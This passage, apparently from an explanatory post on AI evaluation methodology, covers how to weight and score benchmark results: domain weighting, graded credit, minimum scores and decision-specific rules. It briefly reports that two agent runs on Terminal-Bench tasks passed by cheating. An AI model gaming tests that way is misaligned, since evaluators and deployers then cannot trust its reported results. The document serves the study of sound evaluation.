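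Weighting items by discrimination can make an unrepresentative test worse. If a test has 95 coding items and five strategy memos, it mostly estimates coding ability. The memos may then have a discrimination of 0.3 and the coding items 1.5, so each memo counts a fifth as much as a coding item. That is sensible for estimating coding ability, but bad for finding out whether the system can write memos.

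### Weighting domains by their share of the work

To describe real work, an evaluator should weight each domain by its share of that work:

score = (share of domain 1 × pass rate in domain 1) + (share of domain 2 × pass rate in domain 2) + …

Suppose easy-to-check tasks make up 80% of a test but only 30% of a job, and a system passes 90% of these tasks and 40% of the others. Its test score is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40, or 80%. Weighting the tasks by their share of the job instead gives 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.40, or 55%.

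The evaluator should measure each domain's share of the work in a way that suits the question. Someone planning staff numbers might use hours, while someone worried about costly mistakes might use the value at stake. The test items within each domain also have to resemble the work, or the evaluator will give a large weight to the wrong tasks.

Reweighting makes the score less precise. If the test has 100 items, the standard error rises from about 3.5 percentage points to 7.7, because 20 hard-to-check items now determine 70% of the score. Adding hundreds of easy-to-check items would hardly help, but raising the number of hard-to-check items from 20 to 80 would reduce the standard error to about 4 points.

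Reweighting can also magnify grading errors. In an earlier example, the lenient essay judge gave a score of 69% when the true success rate was 40%. This error adds about 6 points to the total if essays have a weight of 20%, but about 20 points if they have a weight of 70%. The evaluator should therefore correct each domain's pass rate for grading errors before reweighting.

Reweighting fails when a domain has no graded items, because there is no pass rate to weight. Suppose the hard-to-check 70% of the job is split between report writing (20% of the job) and negotiation (50%), and the test has items only for report writing. The tested half of the job contributes 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40, or 35 percentage points. The total could be anywhere from 35% to 85%, depending on how well the system negotiates.

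A common shortcut is to drop the missing domain and rescale the other weights. That gives 0.35 / 0.50, or 70%, which is correct only if the system negotiates as well as it does the rest of the job on average. If it succeeds at 40% of negotiations, the right figure is 55%. A demand profile could give a better guess, but it would rely on results from text items that somebody could already grade, so it might miss whatever makes negotiation different.

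Having experts grade even 25 negotiations would shrink the range due to the missing domain from 50 points to about 19. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* suggests dropping the requirement that benchmarks be easy to grade, but acknowledges that this takes more time and money.

### Human time and other task features

Weighting tasks by the time they take people is one way to approximate their share of the work. If an agent completes 16 half-hour tasks and fails one eight-hour task, it scores 94% when tasks count equally but only 50% when they are weighted by time. The longer task isn't necessarily harder in any other sense. *General Scales* points out that ten simple additions take longer than one and leave more room for error, but require no more mathematical skill.

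METR's time horizons use the time a task takes humans as a measure of difficulty, not as a weight. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that a difficulty measure used for forecasting should be measurable before AI can do the task, easy to interpret, stable in its trend over time, and sufficient, meaning that it explains most of what makes a task hard. Human time does reasonably well on the first three criteria, but perhaps not on sufficiency. If it were sufficient, AI would be equally likely to complete two-hour tasks whether they were clearly specified or vague. If AI is worse at the vague ones, a test made up mostly of clear tasks will overstate the horizon, even if the human times are accurate.

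Price can be a poor proxy for difficulty. SWE-Lancer lists what clients paid for each freelance programming task, but payment correlated surprisingly little with how hard the task was. Payment may still be a reasonable weight for estimating how much paid work AI could do.

The post's alternative is to record a portfolio of features for each task:

- the time it takes a person, with and without AI
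- the cost of human labour, and the combined cost of human and AI labour
- how long a similar task takes from start to finish in practice
- what someone would pay for the result
- how much information a person had to give the AI

An evaluator can then test which features predict failure and examine the tasks where those predictions are poor. Ease of checking should be one of these features. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* reports METR's suggestion that agents do better on MirrorCode, a benchmark of rebuilding software, than on its time-horizon suite because MirrorCode has precise specifications that agents can check, or because developers already train on similar tasks. A portfolio that included tasks with only one of these properties could help to separate the two explanations.

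Portfolios are harder to use than a single measure. Most people can roughly picture an eight-hour task, but not a task described by eight feature values. A forecast that uses many features can also fit past results well and still predict new ones badly. The analysis of METR's tasks described earlier found hardly any features that explained which tasks were unusually easy for AI.

If an evaluator wants a single number, the post favours the combined cost of human and AI labour. People increasingly refuse to do long software tasks without AI, and this measure lets them work as they normally would. If someone spends three hours at $100 an hour and $40 on an AI agent, the task costs $340. But AI gets cheaper and people change how they use it, so a year later the same task might cost $150. The post therefore suggests keeping separate sets of tasks for different dates.

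### Graded credit

A pass-or-fail rule gives the same credit to a program that barely meets a speed requirement and to one that runs ten times faster. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) rescored existing runs from eight benchmarks to see how much this matters.

Their clearest example is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. When a pass meant beating the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40, and the top ten models were statistically indistinguishable. Nearly half of all runs beat the median contestant, but a pass-or-fail score doesn't show by how much. Rescoring the same runs with credit for the margin separated the top ten into three groups. Giving partial credit to runs that fell short of the median made no difference.

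Raising the passing threshold worked less well. When models had to beat the contest winner to pass, the newer models separated into two groups, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every contest. Each threshold was useful only for distinguishing between models that performed near it.

For a quantity J, such as speed, the researchers give credit relative to a baseline and a strong reference solution:

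credit = log(J / J_baseline) / log(J_reference / J_baseline)

Credit ranges from 0 to 3, and a solution that fails a separate test of correctness gets 0. If the reference solution doubles the baseline's speed, an agent that doubles it gets 1, one that quadruples it gets 2, and one that increases it eightfold or more gets 3. The logarithm makes each doubling worth the same, and the upper limit stops a few tasks from dominating the average.

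Graded credit isn't always more informative than pass-or-fail scoring. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass-or-fail scores separated the top ten models into four groups, while graded credit separated them into only three. On METR's tasks, fewer than 4% of runs beat the human reference, so measuring how far they exceeded it added little information. That margin is useful mainly when many systems have already reached the passing standard.

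Weighting also doesn't correct a lenient test. On SWE-bench Verified, stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. In a new set of runs on Terminal-Bench tasks, two passed by cheating, and both had unusual measurements. Rewarding those measurements without a strict correctness test would have given the cheats extra credit.

Many tasks have no quantity that could support graded credit. Dong and colleagues found one in 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, but in none of 80 sampled from SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks. Limiting an evaluation to tasks with such a quantity would select even more heavily for work that is easy to check.

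A rubric can give partial credit on tasks that have no natural quantity to measure. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 software tasks, lists weighted criteria for each task. Four of the models it tested earned full credit in 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, too few to distinguish most of them. With partial credit, they averaged 32.2% to 40.0%. Partial credit makes it easier to compare weak models, but a score of 40% doesn't mean the model completes 40% of the tasks. If a client can use only finished work, the full-credit rate is the figure to report.

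### Minimum scores

An average can hide a weak result in one domain behind a strong one in another. A system that passes 95% of coding items and 20% of security items averages 57.5% if the domains have equal weight, but nobody should let it deploy code without review. Requiring a minimum score in every domain prevents a high score in one from making up for a low score in another.

Some benchmarks use similar rules within a single task. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* caps the score of a run that misses an essential criterion, for example at 0.60. It also has separate gates, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, which carry no points, so a run can't make up for failing them with good work elsewhere. *HEPTABench* (2026), a particle physics benchmark, gives partial credit for results close to the reference, but an agent that fails a gating stage gets no credit for any later stage. This makes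 sense when the later results depend on the earlier stage.

Minimum scores are sensitive to chance. Suppose a system's true success rate is 85% in each of ten domains, and it must score at least 80% in each to pass. With 20 items per domain, it would pass only about 15% of the time. With 200 items per domain, it would pass about 80% of the time. An evaluator who uses minimum scores therefore needs enough items in every domain, including the expensive ones.

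The rule also needs reliable graders. Datacurve estimates that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accept only 76% of correct patches, so even a perfect system would usually miss an 80% minimum. If a lenient judge passes 75% of bad work and 96% of good work, however, a system that succeeds only a quarter of the time would score 80% and meet the minimum.

### Separate scores by ease of checking

An evaluator can also publish one score for work that is easy to check and another for the rest. For the system described earlier, these would be 90% and 40%. A company where 30% of the work is easy to check could then calculate an overall score of 55%, and one where 90% of the work is easy to check could calculate 85%. The evaluator doesn't need to know either company's mix of work.

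Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does something similar for subjects such as software engineering and mathematics. It generally keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index, but recalculates each model's capability from one domain's benchmarks. This shows how much a model's score depends on which benchmarks are used. Grouping benchmarks by ease of checking instead would test more directly whether progress carries over from easy-to-check work to harder-to-check work, although there may be too few hard-to-check benchmarks for a reliable index.

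Each score should come with its number of items and estimates of f and s. Otherwise, readers may trust a 69% from a lenient essay judge as much as a 69% from a good test suite. Separate scores make a better calculation possible, but readers have to do it themselves, and they may instead quote only the higher score or take a simple average.

### Choosing a rule for the decision

| Decision | Suitable rule |
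|---|---|
| Which of two versions of a model is more capable | Item response weights, with discounts for known leniency |
| How much of a job to give to AI | Domain weights based on the job, with a range for untested work |
| When AI might be able to do longer projects | Human time, alongside other task features |
| Which system writes the fastest or most accurate program | Graded credit after a strict correctness test |
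| Whether a system can act without supervision | A minimum score in every domain |
| What to publish for readers with different needs | Separate scores by ease of checking |

Safety decisions also depend on which mistake would do more harm. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let an AI system prescribe drugs unsupervised, and approving an unfit system would do 19 times as much harm as rejecting a fit one. The hospital should approve the system only if the chance that it is fit is above 19/20, or 95%. Because overstating competence is the more dangerous error here, the evaluator should use strict graders with a very low f, require success on every try, and compare the lower end of each domain's margin of error with the minimum score.

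A test for dangerous capabilities needs the opposite approach. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and missing that ability would do 19 times as much harm as restricting a harmless model. The developer should restrict the model if the chance that it has the ability is above 5%. Because understating competence does more harm in this case, the evaluator should allow many tries, use the upper end of the margin of error, and make sure that the grader doesn't reject successful attacks over minor details.

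Averages are also misleading in this case. A model that succeeds at 90% of one kind of attack and none of nine others averages 9%, but an attacker needs only the one that works, so the evaluator should look at the highest score for any kind. If a single attack requires several steps, the model's weakest step may limit what it can do alone, but a person who handles that step can remove that limit.

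A lenient first check can be useful for dangerous capabilities as long as another check follows it. If 10 of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded, a quick grader that passes 99% of successful attacks and 20% of failed ones will pass about 208. Experts can then review those 208 instead of all 1,000 and will probably find nearly every success. A stricter grader that passed only 60% of successful attacks would leave them less to read but would miss about four of the ten successes.
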